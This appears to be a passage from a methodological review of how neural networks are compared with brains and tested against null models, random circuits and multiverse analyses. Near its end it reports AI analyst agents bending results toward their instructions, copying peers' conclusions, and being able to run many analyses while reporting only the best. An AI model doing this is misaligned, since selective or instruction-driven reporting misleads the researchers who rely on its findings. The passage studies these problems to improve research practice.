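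*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) and *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same three datasets. Their main objection is to how the data were split into training and test sets. In the largest dataset, people read passages of three or four sentences. The original analysis assigned sentences to the two sets at random, so a test sentence often had neighbours from its own passage in the training set. Brain activity changes slowly, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, so responses to neighbouring sentences resemble each other.

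To see how much this helps, they built a model that knows nothing about language. It gives neighbouring sentences similar lists of numbers and sentences from different passages completely unrelated ones. For two passages of two sentences, the lists could be

(1, 0.5, 0, 0), (0.5, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0.5), (0, 0, 0.5, 1).

If the first sentence is in the training set, a regression can predict that the response to the second will be similar. If researchers hold out the whole passage, the regression has no information for making this prediction, because the first two columns are always zero in the training data.

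With shuffled sentences, this model predicted brain activity about as well as GPT2-XL or better in all three datasets. With whole passages, sentences or stories held out, its score fell to zero. GPT2-XL's score also fell but stayed above zero, so it captured something beyond closeness in time.

Shuffling inflated the scores and also changed which layers scored best. In the passage dataset, the early and late layers of GPT2-XL scored best with shuffled sentences, while the middle layers scored best with whole passages held out. The correlation between the two patterns ranged from −0.60 to −0.86, depending on how the researchers combined activity across words. Anyone who used shuffled data to find the most brain-like layer would have chosen one of the layers that scored worst on held-out passages. Of the eight studies that Hadidi and colleagues identified as using shuffled splits, only one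 clearly reported it.

The link between how well a model predicts the next word and how well it predicts brain activity also depended on how the data were split into training and test sets. With contiguous test data, the link was significant only if the comparison included static word embeddings as well as models that take context into account.

The method of combining a model's activity across words introduced another bias. Schrimpf and colleagues used each sentence's last token, which favors models that read from left to right, because in those models only the last token can reflect the whole sentence. With this method, left-to-right models significantly outperformed models that read in both directions in 51.1% of comparisons on the passage dataset. When Hadidi and colleagues instead averaged or summed over all the tokens, the share was below 10%.

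### What simple features explain

Even with proper splits, GPT2-XL's score might come from uninteresting properties of the text. To measure this, Feghhi and colleagues fitted a baseline of simple features, the language model, and both together. The share of the model's score that the baseline also explains is

1 − (R² of both − R² of baseline) / (R² of language model).

If the three values are 0.035 for the baseline, 0.040 for the language model and 0.043 for both together, the share is 1 − (0.043 − 0.035)/0.040 = 80%. The next table gives the shares from the later paper. For the passages, the simple features were the sentence's position, its word count and static word embeddings. Position and word rate were enough for the other two datasets.

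| Dataset | Closeness in time, shuffled splits | Simple features, contiguous splits |
|---|---|---|
| Brain scans, short passages | Over 80% | Over 85% |
| Electrodes on the brain, single sentences | Over 50% | Over 80% |
| Brain scans, stories | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The figures for stories are unreliable because the formula divides by the variance GPT2-XL explained, which was almost zero. GPT2-XL also explained little of the variance for the passages, between 3% and 4% in held-out responses in Feghhi and colleagues' version. Noise correction can turn this into a large share of the "explainable" variance, but explaining so little of the total makes it hard to distinguish one theory of language from another.

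For GPT2-XL with random weights, position and word rate explained over 98% of the score in every dataset. Feghhi and colleagues also explained how an untrained network encodes them. Its activation function turns inputs that average zero into outputs that average slightly more than zero. Summing the activity for all the words in a sentence accumulates this surplus, so longer sentences get larger totals. The network also adds a fixed list of numbers for each position in the text, and even if these numbers are random, sentences in the same position receive similar ones. The untrained model's score is therefore poor evidence that transformers process language like brains.

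The baseline can also predict brain activity that reflects real language processing. In the electrode recordings, activity at many sites rises over a sentence as its meaning builds up, so a feature that only counts words will predict that rise. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate position from content that changes with position. Their results show that these datasets can't establish what GPT2-XL shares with the brain, so the two may still share nontrivial features.

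### How far the criticism extends

Nastase (2025, *Open reviews*) agreed, in a signed review of a preprint of the later paper, that shuffled splits had undermined central results, but he warned against dismissing the whole field. Most of the studies he checked had held out continuous stretches of time or entire stories. Hadidi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in the published version, finding that only one of 28 language studies that used other datasets had used shuffled splits.

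Nastase also objected to the data. The three datasets have only five to ten participants each, and most of the material is unlike ordinary stories. The analysis covered only brain areas that respond more to sentences than to lists of nonwords. These areas may be active throughout any sentence, which leaves less variation for a language model to explain. Larger studies have also found the link between next-word prediction and brain scores, including one that recorded about 100 people with each of two methods. Hadidi and colleagues accept this and limit their conclusions to the three datasets, describing the wider evidence as mixed but leaning positive.

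In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) applied a much stricter set of tests to three other datasets, and none of 146 comparisons between models and brains passed. In one dataset, recordings from one person also failed the test of similarity to another person's, so a language model's failure on that test is weak evidence that it is unlike a brain.

### Visual cortex

A different problem with comparisons to visual cortex is that too many models do well. According to Höfling and colleagues, Conwell and colleagues (2024) found that very different architectures reached similar scores, and that the variety of images in the training data had the most consistent effect.

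Höfling and colleagues found much the same with 47 image and video models. The V-JEPA 2 family of video models scored highest overall, closely followed by CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and a model that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes. For most brain regions, several models were statistically tied with the best. On regression, the best models matched a brain at least as well as another brain did in almost every region, so that score could hardly distinguish between them.

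Networks trained on different objectives again seem to match the brain about equally well, which could have two explanations. Networks that learn from enough varied images may converge on similar representations, in which case the match with the brain is real but not due to any one task. Or the measure may be too flexible to detect differences between the networks.

To separate these, Höfling and colleagues compared each brain region with all the others. The primary visual cortex of one person resembles some regions of another person's brain more than others, which gives it a characteristic profile. A network layer that truly matches this region should have the same profile. The profiles were very stable across people, but even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them, and models with tied scores differed sharply. At least some of the apparent equivalence therefore came from the measure.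 (This analysis used RSA, which had not reached its limit as regression had.)

### New stimuli and synthesised images

The best argument for regression scores is that they test predictions about stimuli the regression was not fitted to. If the test data are well separated from the training data, a network has to capture something that generalises to score well. Few other theories in neuroscience make such detailed predictions about arbitrary images or sentences.

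Researchers can also use a fitted model to design new stimuli. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used a network model of the visual cortex to synthesise images meant to drive chosen sites in monkeys' brains. The images drove many of those sites more strongly than natural images had. Designing such images is a harder test of a model than predicting responses to more photographs, because the images lie outside the range that the regression was fitted on. A model that had fitted only coincidences in a set of photographs would probably have failed.

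Bowers and colleagues (2023) nevertheless argued that most claims about similarity between networks and human vision rest on correlations, and that researchers should instead test specific hypotheses by varying one property of the stimuli at a time. Golan and colleagues replied that networks are a language for expressing hypotheses rather than a single hypothesis, so when existing models fail such tests, that is a reason to build better ones. Both sides can accept the image-synthesis result. It supports the network and its fitted regression as a model of how neurons respond, but it would not show that the brain shares this network's training objective if networks trained for other purposes could produce equally effective images.

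## Choosing null models and testing against them

A null model is a system that lacks the structure a researcher claims to have found. Running the same analysis on it shows what results to expect when that structure is absent. Untrained networks, filtered noise and shuffled stimuli are all null models, and the same result can differ significantly from one but not from another. A researcher has to choose a null model, decide how many copies to run, and check that the test could have detected the structure if it were there.

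### The salmon and the random network

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it what emotion each person must have been feeling. They tested 8,064 voxels for a difference in signal between the photographs and rest. Sixteen passed a threshold of p < 0.001, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. About eight should pass by chance, and sixteen is not surprising because the analysis smooths the scan, which makes neighbouring voxels tend to pass together. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxels passed, even at a threshold of 0.25.

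In a longer article with the same title, Bennett and colleagues counted how many brain-imaging studies made this correction. In the journal *NeuroImage*, 193 of 260 relevant studies from 2008 did, so about a quarter did not. They also warned that the correction does not fix the separate error of selecting voxels for their strong effect and then reporting the size of that effect from the same data.

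*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, describes a probe that could predict the sentiment of film reviews from a BERT model's activity, even though the model's weights were random. They ran 300 sentences through the model and averaged its activity over each one. Several principal components (the main directions along which the activity varied) also correlated with sentiment.

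Correcting for multiple comparisons removes the salmon's active voxels because they arose by chance. It doesn't remove the signal in the random network, which is real because random weights preserve the differences between words. Suppose a probe on a random network classifies 65% of 1,000 reviews correctly. Guessing would give 50% with a standard error of 1.6 points, so the probe is about 9.5 standard errors above chance. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, would require only about 4.4 standard errors even for 8,064 tests. A larger sample would make the result even more significant. Researchers therefore need to compare the trained network with random networks instead of with guessing.

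### What each null model tests

Null models differ in what they keep from the original system, and so in the question they answer.

| Null model | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Network at its initial weights | Architecture and starting point | Did training add anything? |
| Re-drawn weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones | Architecture and typical size of the weights | Does the result depend on how training arranged the weights, or only on their scale? |
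| Random layers with trained embeddings | What training stored about each token separately | Did the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its activity | Could the probe have fitted arbitrary labels as well? |
| Random rotation of the activity | Distances between activity patterns | Does the result depend on particular units or directions? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Everything learned up to that point | Did the structure develop along with the ability it is meant to explain? |
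| Noise in place of the input | The trained network | Does the result depend on consistent information in the input? |

A suitable null model removes the property the claim is about, and removing it must change the score. Rotating a layer cannot test whether a linear probe can read a variable from it, because the probe can read the rotated layer equally well. Rotation does suit claims about the tuning of single units. Shuffled labels are too weak a null for a claim about learning, because the version of BERT with random weights would also beat them.

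*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026) shows how much the choice of null model can matter. An AI system proposed and tested 141 hypotheses about models trained on gene activity in single cells. One was that scGPT, one of these models, arranges genes in loops. When the null model shuffled each coordinate of the representation across genes, the loops were significant in 11 of 12 layers for lung tissue and in all 12 for two other datasets. But none of 24 tests was significant against a null model that rewired the graph linking each gene to its nearest neighbours, while keeping the number of links per gene.

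Kendiukhov concludes that the loops depend on exactly which genes are neighbours. The result seems to suggest the opposite, because rewiring changes the neighbours, and the real graph did not have significantly more loop structure than the rewired ones. The representation has more loops than scattered coordinates would have, but apparently no more than a random graph with the same number of links per gene.

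About 27 of the 141 hypotheses beat the first null model the system tried on them, but fewer than 15 passed when they had to beat all the null models at once. About seven of the 141 would pass by chance at a 5% threshold, so the multiple-comparisons problem from the dead salmon study applies here as well.

### The Monte Carlo test

To turn the comparison into a statistical test, a researcher repeats the whole analysis on B null models. This includes training a new probe or finding a new circuit for each one. The p-value is

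p = (1 + number of nulls scoring at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1).

The formula adds 1 to the numerator and denominator because it counts the real network as one of the draws. If the real network were no different from the nulls, each of the B + 1 networks would be equally likely to score highest, so the real one would score highest with probability 1/(B + 1).

With 20 nulls, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If one null matches the real network, p rises to 2/21, or 0.095. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) uses 999 randomised gene networks, which allows p-values as low as 0.001.

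Méloux and colleagues point out that the test is valid for any number of nulls and that 20 are enough to get a p-value below 0.05. But a researcher who tests 12 layers and applies the Bonferroni correction needs a p-value of at most 0.05/12, or 0.0042, which takes at least 239 nulls. The researcher could use fewer nulls by running a single test that compares the best layer's score in the real network with the best layer's score in each null, much as Gröger and colleagues did with shuffled stimuli.

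The p-value shows only that the real network ranked first, not by how much. Suppose 20 random networks score between 0.600 and 0.610 on some measure. A trained network gets p = 0.048 whether it scores 0.612 or 0.95, although only the second score suggests that training made a substantial difference. Researchers should therefore also report the gap between the real network's score and the null scores, in the units of the score. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the null scores can make a tiny gap look enormous when those scores are nearly identical.

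### What random networks leave of probing results

Méloux and colleagues applied the test to three probing tasks, with 20 random networks for each. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT classified the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from film reviews far better than guessing. No layer was significantly better than the random networks, although the later layers came closer.

This is weak evidence that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment. Averaging a random network's activity over a sentence gives something like a count of how often each word appears, which leaves little room for a better representation of sentiment to improve on it.

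For parts of speech, only the results for BERT's middle layers were still significant when compared with random networks, and the effect was considerably smaller. Earlier studies had also found the highest accuracy in the middle layers, so the part of the result that remained was already the most robust.

The third task was to predict the coordinates of places from their names, using the small language model Pythia-160M. Here the null models kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone did much better than guessing. Méloux and colleagues describe the trained layers' improvement over random ones as slight, yet by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations. Had they randomised the embeddings too, they would have credited the layers with geographical information that the embeddings already contained.

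### When there are too few nulls

With few null models, even a large gap may not be significant. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) trained 25 small language models, five on children's stories in English and 20 on various forms of computer code, and used regression to predict brain responses to English sentences from each model's activity. On one set of brain scans, the average correlation was 0.122 for the English models, 0.069 for the code models and 0.064 for three models with random weights. The random-weight models scored nearly as high as the code models, but a researcher who saw only the 0.069 might have concluded that training on code makes a network more like a brain.

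The English models' lead was 0.057 over the random networks and 0.053 over the code models, but only the lead over the code models was significant after correction (p < 0.001, compared with p = 0.145 for the random networks). The lead over the random networks was not significant because there were only three of them, too few to give a good estimate of how much random networks vary.

A rank test doesn't help much either. All five English models scored above all three random ones. There are 56 ways to choose which three of eight models rank lowest, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/56, or 0.036, which is too large to be significant after correcting for the study's twelve comparisons. Random networks need no training, so adding more would have been an easy improvement.

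### Testing circuits against other circuits

For a claim about a circuit, the natural null model is another circuit in the same network. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) tested six published circuits this way. Two came from compiled transformers like those Miller and colleagues used, so the correct circuit was known. The other four, which researchers had found in trained networks, included the GPT-2 small circuits for indirect object identification and for "greater-than", the task of completing a sentence with a year later than the one it mentions.

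They began with three strict requirements:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full network should be equally likely to outperform each other on a random example.
- Independence: without the circuit, the rest of the network should perform in a way unrelated to the full network's performance.
- Minimality: no connection in the circuit should be superfluous. To measure what removing a superfluous connection does, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those.

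The compiled circuits met all three criteria. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences met the last two, and one for completing the documentation of Python functions met only minimality. The two GPT-2 circuits met none. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the other, with little effect on how well either circuit reproduced the network's behaviour.

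Both GPT-2 circuits still reproduced the network's behaviour more faithfully than random circuits containing 90% of the network's connections. Failing the strict tests therefore means that a circuit is incomplete or contains unnecessary parts, not that it is no better than a random one.

Removal gave less consistent results. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing equally large random circuits from the rest of the network. But when the random circuits could also include connections from the proposed circuit, removing the documentation circuit no longer did clearly more damage than removing a random one. When Shi and colleagues removed circuits by replacing their activity with values from an altered prompt, removing either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than removing the entire network. This did not happen when they set activity to zero, so they advise against judging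 a circuit only by the effect of removing it.

How researchers draw the random circuits also matters. Shi and colleagues built theirs from complete paths between input and output. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models distinguish living from non-living things, sampled individual connections instead. Its circuits scored 86 to 94 percentage points higher on faithfulness than the random ones in four models. Connections sampled one at a time may rarely form a working path, so this null model is probably easy to beat.

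Circuit size can also distort the comparison with random circuits. With Mahale's published settings for circuit discovery, 73% of pairs of circuits led to different statements about GPT-2, compared with 68% of pairs of random circuits, which makes the real circuits look less consistent than random ones. But random circuits with more than 1,000 connections touch every component of the network, so they all lead to the same statement. Among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs of real circuits led to different statements, compared with 42% of pairs of random ones.

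A circuit for a different task is a harder null model than a random set of components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five language models. For most tasks, disabling the attention heads and MLP blocks in the task's circuit reduced accuracy more than disabling a random set of the same size and composition. But disabling another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. Circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP blocks.

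The comparison with random sets supports the claim that the model needs these components, but not that they are its mechanism for a particular task such as addition, because the circuit for answering science questions might pass the same test. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but they varied so much between examples that the neurons appearing in the circuits for at least half the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit.

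### Matching a null and beating one

Parra notes that an untrained transformer, despite its random weights, already has a vocabulary learned from text, information about word order, and layers that combine words in nonlinear ways. If a trained network scores no higher than a random one, there is no evidence that training produced the representation. The representation may still be present, and the trained network may have learned to use information that random weights would also have preserved. The KAIST researchers who found face-selective units in untrained networks reported the match between random and trained networks as their discovery.

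Beating a null model rules out only that null model. A network can differ from a random one for many reasons besides the one a researcher proposes. For example, the enrichment test in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* rejected every null candidate but still accepted many latents even though ablation did not support their proposed effects.

### Positive controls

Researchers also need to check that a test can detect the structure they are looking for, because a test that rejects everything never produces a false positive. They can check this with a positive control, a system known to have that structure, such as Shi and colleagues' compiled transformers. Two of Shi and colleagues' strict tests pass a circuit when they find no significant difference, which could also happen because the test is too weak. They did not measure how often the tests miss a real difference. The compiled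 circuits show that correct circuits can pass, and the failures of the GPT-2 circuits show that the tests have at least some power to reject.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* uses an example from physics to show why both kinds of control are needed. Physicists often replace a complicated system with a few variables whose current values predict their future values. A description that sets every state to zero is perfectly predictable in this way, because zero always follows zero, and it passed the usual test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. A second test, which required the description to preserve chosen measurable quantities, rejected it every time. On artificial systems with known answers, the two tests together rejected all 72 null descriptions and accepted all 24 correct ones. When an algorithm had to estimate the correct descriptions, the tests accepted only 17 of 24.

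Researchers can also plant a signal of known strength. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) examines whether signals inside image classifiers carry information about uncertainty beyond what the outputs contain. In one setting, a simple comparison of accuracy indicated extra information in 16 of 20 runs with a weak planted signal, but also in 11 of 20 with pure noise. A stricter test indicated it in 11 of 20 runs with the signal and in none with noise. The stricter test is clearly better, but it missed the signal in nearly half the runs, so a negative result from it would not show that extra information is absent.

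A finding of "no effect" might only mean that the test was weak, so *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) recommends stating the smallest effect a test could have detected before reporting that an effect is absent. Others can then use the result, which might read "no effect larger than 0.10."

### Objections and exceptions

Méloux and colleagues reply to five alternatives to their statistical approach. One is that each failure is specific to a particular method, so researchers need better methods rather than more statistics. They answer that most improvements so far, such as less flexible probes and random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced case by case. This describes past improvements fairly, but it doesn't show that every future method will need the same kind of remedy.

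Two other objections concern the choice between explanations that fit equally well. Some researchers hold that a network implements one particular algorithm and that the task is to find it. Méloux and colleagues don't dispute this, but reply that the evidence must then single out that algorithm. Others would choose the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues partly agree, but if two identical units can each perform the computation, the two circuits that use only one of them are equally simple. Null models don't settle this either, because both circuits would outperform random ones.

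In a fourth view, Bordt and colleagues treat explanations as descriptive statistics of a function, with no claims about causes. Méloux and colleagues accept this for claims about what a researcher can read from a network, but argue that claims about what a component does require interventions. Finally, pragmatists judge explanations by whether they help with practical tasks. Méloux and colleagues sympathise, but note that a test of usefulness also needs a null model. If an explanation derived from a random network helps just as much, the original explanation's usefulness is not evidence that it describes the trained network.

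Computing time also matters when choosing a null model. Shuffling labels or rotating activity takes almost no computing, and probes are quick to retrain, but sparse autoencoders take longer. Korznikov and colleagues' took 12 hours each, so training one for each of 20 random networks would take 240 hours on a single GPU. That is practical for one layer of a small model, but much less so for every layer of a large one.

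Méloux and colleagues exempt three kinds of work from their framework: exploratory studies, which generate hypotheses instead of testing them; studies of what people understand from an explanation; and systems that researchers cannot describe as a causal model with a fixed distribution of inputs. Exempting exploratory studies is sensible because requiring a test for every hunch would discourage people from exploring. But this exemption could cover a large share of interpretability research, and researchers need to test a pattern found by exploring on new data before presenting it as a finding.

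## Measuring how much a result depends on the researcher's choices

To find out which of their choices produced a positive result, researchers have to repeat the study with other choices. A comparison with null models does not show this. Repeating a study is easier with networks than with people, because a new network requires only computing time.

### A worked example

The researcher lists the defensible options for each choice, then trains and analyses a network for every combination, or for a random sample of combinations if there are too many to run. They then calculate the share of runs that show the representation, both overall and for each option.

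Suppose a researcher trains networks on one task with every combination of 4 architectures, 4 activation functions, 5 encodings of the training target and 3 seeds, for a total of 4 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 240 runs. The representation appears in 12 runs (5%), all of which use ReLU units and the same target encoding, which we can call E.

| Choice | Runs that show the representation | Spread between options |
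|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 3 of 60 (5%) with each of the four | 0 points |
| Activation function | 12 of 60 (20%) with ReLU, none with the others | 20 points |
| Target | 12 of 48 (25%) with target E, none with the others | 25 points |

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) call this spread the choice's invalidation rate. In one management study they reanalysed, the conclusion held in 58% of analyses that used the published definition of the outcome and 2% of those that used an alternative, a spread of 56 points.

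All 240 networks learned the same task, so the task cannot explain why 12 have the representation and 228 do not. The target explains this much better. Runs that differ only in seed are not independent, so we can count the 80 settings instead, of which 4 were positive. If the target made no difference, all four would share a target with probability

5 × (16 × 15 × 14 × 13) / (80 × 79 × 78 × 77) ≈ 0.006.

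But looking at one choice at a time can hide the effect of a combination. Only 12 runs had both target E and ReLU units, and all 12 developed the representation. Neither choice was enough alone, so the researcher should also break the results down by pairs of choices.

Every run in the sweep used the same task, so the sweep does not yet show whether the task matters. Twelve more runs with target E and ReLU but a different task could test this. If the representation still appears, the original task was not necessary. The single-layer network that formed lattices without path integration provided this kind of test in the grid-cell dispute.

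The overall share means little, as in the sweep of more than 11,000 path-integrating networks. A researcher who tried only target E would have reported 25%, and one who also used only ReLU units would have reported 100%.

### Specification curves

In what social scientists call a multiverse analysis, researchers run every reasonable combination of analytic choices on one dataset. Mahale's grid of circuit-discovery settings was an example from interpretability. In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) proposed a way to display and test the results. They sort the estimates from lowest to highest and mark the choices behind each one underneath, so readers can see which choices tend to produce the lowest and highest estimates. They include only analyses that fit the theory, should be statistically valid and do not duplicate one another.

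"Specification Curve Analysis" uses as its main example a published claim that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people. The paper identifies five decisions, including which storms to leave out and how to measure a name's femininity, and combines the options into 1,728 reasonable analyses. The estimates ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more. Most had the predicted sign, but only 37, about 2%, supported the claim at the 5% level.

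Because the analyses share the same data, counting the significant ones is not a proper test. Simonsohn and colleagues shuffle the names among the storms, which removes any link between names and deaths, and rerun all 1,728 analyses. Repeating this many times shows what the whole curve looks like when names have no effect. Researchers can do the same with networks by running null models through the entire sweep.

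Thresholds and probe settings are chosen after training and affect only how the network is measured, so a solid finding should hold under reasonable changes to them. Changing the architecture or target, which are chosen before training, produces a different network. If the representation then disappears, the researcher has learned something about its cause, and the original observation may still be correct.

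### Combinations that are not equally sensible

The main objection to multiverse analysis is that it can hide a few good analyses among many bad ones. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, consider five decisions with two options each, where one option of each pair is better justified. Only 1 of the 2⁵ = 32 combinations, or 3%, is fully justified. With three options each, the share is 1 in 243, or 0.4%.

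A real example comes from research on adolescents' well-being and use of digital technology, where the multiverse included more than 15,000 shortened versions of well-being questionnaires. One full questionnaire had 25 items and a reliability of about 0.80, meaning that about 80% of the variation in scores was signal. A single item from it would have a reliability of about 0.14. Such weak measures make a real effect look small, and they made up much of this multiverse.

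Del Giudice and Gangestad therefore sort decisions into three types. If theory gives no reason to prefer one option over the others, researchers should include them all in the multiverse. If one option is clearly better, they should leave out the rest. If it is unclear whether one is better, they can include them all but should treat the analysis as exploratory. Quantitative Social Research's *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025) reports a similar argument that a few well-considered models test robustness better than billions of mechanically combined ones.

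Sorscher and colleagues raise a version of this objection when they defend their grid-cell theory, because the theory had already ruled out many of the targets in the sweep. But the objection applies mainly to the overall share. Adding a sixth target that never produced the result to the invented sweep would lower the overall share from 5% to 4.2% but leave target E's share at 25%.

Researchers can also disagree about which choices are sensible. Gao and Xiao had one AI agent list the possible choices behind ten published studies and another grade them before anyone saw the new estimates. The second agent graded 952 of the 1,857 options valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. In three of the ten studies, it graded the option behind the paper's main result invalid, and the original researchers would presumably disagree. Simonsohn and colleagues accept that a specification curve won't settle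 such disagreements, but it can show whether two researchers disagree about which analyses are valid or only reported different ones.

### How many seeds

If a representation forms in a share q of runs, then n independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Number of seeds | q = 0.5 | q = 0.25 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
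| 29 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.05 |

Three seeds are enough to detect a representation that forms in nearly every run, but if it forms in only a quarter of runs, there is a 42% chance that it will appear in none of the three. Keeping that chance below 5% takes 5 seeds if the representation forms in half of runs, 11 if it forms in a quarter, and 29 if it forms in a tenth.

A sweep can use fewer seeds per setting if some choices turn out not to affect the result. In the invented example, architecture made no difference, so each pair of target and activation function effectively had 12 runs. Finding no representation in 12 runs is reasonable evidence against any q above about 0.22, since (1 − 0.22)¹² ≈ 0.05.

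By the same formula, if a representation forms in 10% of runs, a researcher who trains ten networks with different seeds has a 65% chance of getting it at least once. If the paper describes only the successful network, readers can't tell that most runs fail, so they need to know how many seeds the researcher tried as well as the result.

For scores and counts, the spread between seeds determines how many seeds are needed. Wang and colleagues' model of grid and place cells produced 30.0 ± 19.2 grid-like units, and a single run of a modified version produced 3. If both versions had the same spread and each were run ten times, the difference between their averages would have a standard error of 19.2 × √(2/10) ≈ 8.6. A drop of 27 units in the average would then be about three standard errors, good evidence that the modification mattered.

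### Seventy teams and one set of brain scans

A sweep covers only the options that one researcher thinks of. Many-analyst studies instead give the same data and question to independent teams. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the brain scans of 108 people making risky decisions. Each team used the scans to test the same nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions.

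No two teams analysed the data in the same way. One hypothesis had support from 84.3% of teams, three had support from 5.7% each, and the other five had support from between 21.4% and 37.1%. On average across the nine hypotheses, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, out of a possible maximum of 50%.

Before thresholding, most teams' brain maps were clearly correlated, yet some teams with very similar maps reached opposite verdicts. The verdicts varied about as much when Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied one threshold method and one set of regions to every map, so the teams' different thresholds and regions were probably not the main cause. Small differences between maps were probably enough to change whether a result was significant. Combining the teams' maps gave significant activity for eight of the nine hypotheses. As with grid scores, publishing the continuous results lets readers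 see agreement that is lost when only yes-or-no verdicts are reported.

Some of the variation came from choices that were not defensible. For two of the hypotheses, seven teams had maps that showed the opposite pattern to the majority's. At least four of these teams had used a model that did not separate the effect of potential gains from general activity during the task.

The problem extends well beyond brain imaging. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, at least five analysts reanalysed each of 100 published studies, and 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result within a set tolerance.

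Disagreement between results can also be hard to trace to particular choices. When 73 teams tested the same hypothesis about social policy, the choices that the organisers identified explained only 2.6% of the variance in results. The sources of disagreement are easier to trace in a sweep of networks, because the researcher controls and records every setting.

However, a conclusion can be wrong even when different analyses agree on it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates variation across seeds, data and settings from three other problems: even the best explanation may fit poorly, several may fit equally well, or the measurement may not address the claim. A sweep mainly measures the variation. Even if a probe could read a variable from all 240 networks, that would not show that any of them used it.

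### AI agents as analysts

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated the many-analyst design with AI agents. The agents, built on four language models, each received one of three datasets, a hypothesis and the quantity to estimate. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed an AI auditor's check for valid methods. The results of the approved analyses still differed, on one dataset even in the direction of the effect.

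Agents told to search for supporting results backed the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told that it was implausible. Simply describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a modest effect by comparison. An instruction to "find evidence for" a representation is therefore a researcher degree of freedom, and Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing prompts along with code and data.

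Gao and Xiao had 150 agents test six hypotheses about ten years of stock-market data. For one hypothesis, agents who measured trading volume in dollars typically found that it rose by 6.1% a year, while those who counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. This choice explained 95% of the variance in the estimates. For market efficiency, no single choice explained more than 17%, so a breakdown by choice does not always identify one main source of variation.

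Written reviews by other agents barely reduced the disagreement. Many agents did converge after seeing the five top-rated reports, but apparently by copying them. When measuring trading volume, 87% of agents who had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those who had used shares switched to dollars. Agreement between agents who have seen each other's work is therefore weak evidence that their answer is right.

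Agents may also explore too few options. All 150 fitted a trend line, while 58% of human teams on a similar task calculated relative changes. The agents' instructions may have encouraged the trend line. Choices also differed between models. Among agents running one Claude model, 87% measured efficiency by autocorrelation, while every agent running another used variance ratios. A hundred runs of one model can therefore make a result look more robust than it is.

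A fixed list of choices misses some of this variation. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, note that about a third of the 1,120 analytic decisions recovered from Bertran and colleagues' agents fell outside the list meant to classify them. Balaji and colleagues' system builds its list from the agents' code, which also reveals decisions missing from the written reports. These studies used social, economic and sports data, but a script that trains a probe can also contain unreported decisions, such as which tokens to average over.

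### Analyses that nobody reports

In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) argue that AI makes selective reporting much easier. In their illustration, a single analysis gives a convincing result 2% of the time if the claim is false and 90% if it is true, so a convincing result from one planned analysis multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 0.9/0.02 = 45. If the researcher instead runs 20 independent analyses and reports the best, the probability of a false positive rises to 0.33, and a convincing result multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.33 ≈ 2.7.

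These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for interpretability. But running 20 analyses used to take enough effort to discourage people, and now an agent can run them with little human effort and write up only one. Kamitani and Shirakawa add that independent checking is unlikely to speed up at the same rate.

Many positive results help less than they seem to if they share a cause. In a simple model where every pair of results has correlation ρ, n results carry as much information as

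n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, 240 runs are worth about 10.

Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend recording every analysis and the rule for choosing among them. They also recommend running the whole research process, including the selection, on a case where the claim is false. For an interpretability agent, this could mean giving it a network with random weights and the same instructions, then counting how often it reports a discovery. Testing only the final probe on random networks would miss the effect of the agent's search.

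The low cost of agents also makes multiverse analysis more practical. Gao and Xiao's reanalyses cost a median of $56 per paper.

### Preregistration, confirmation and prediction

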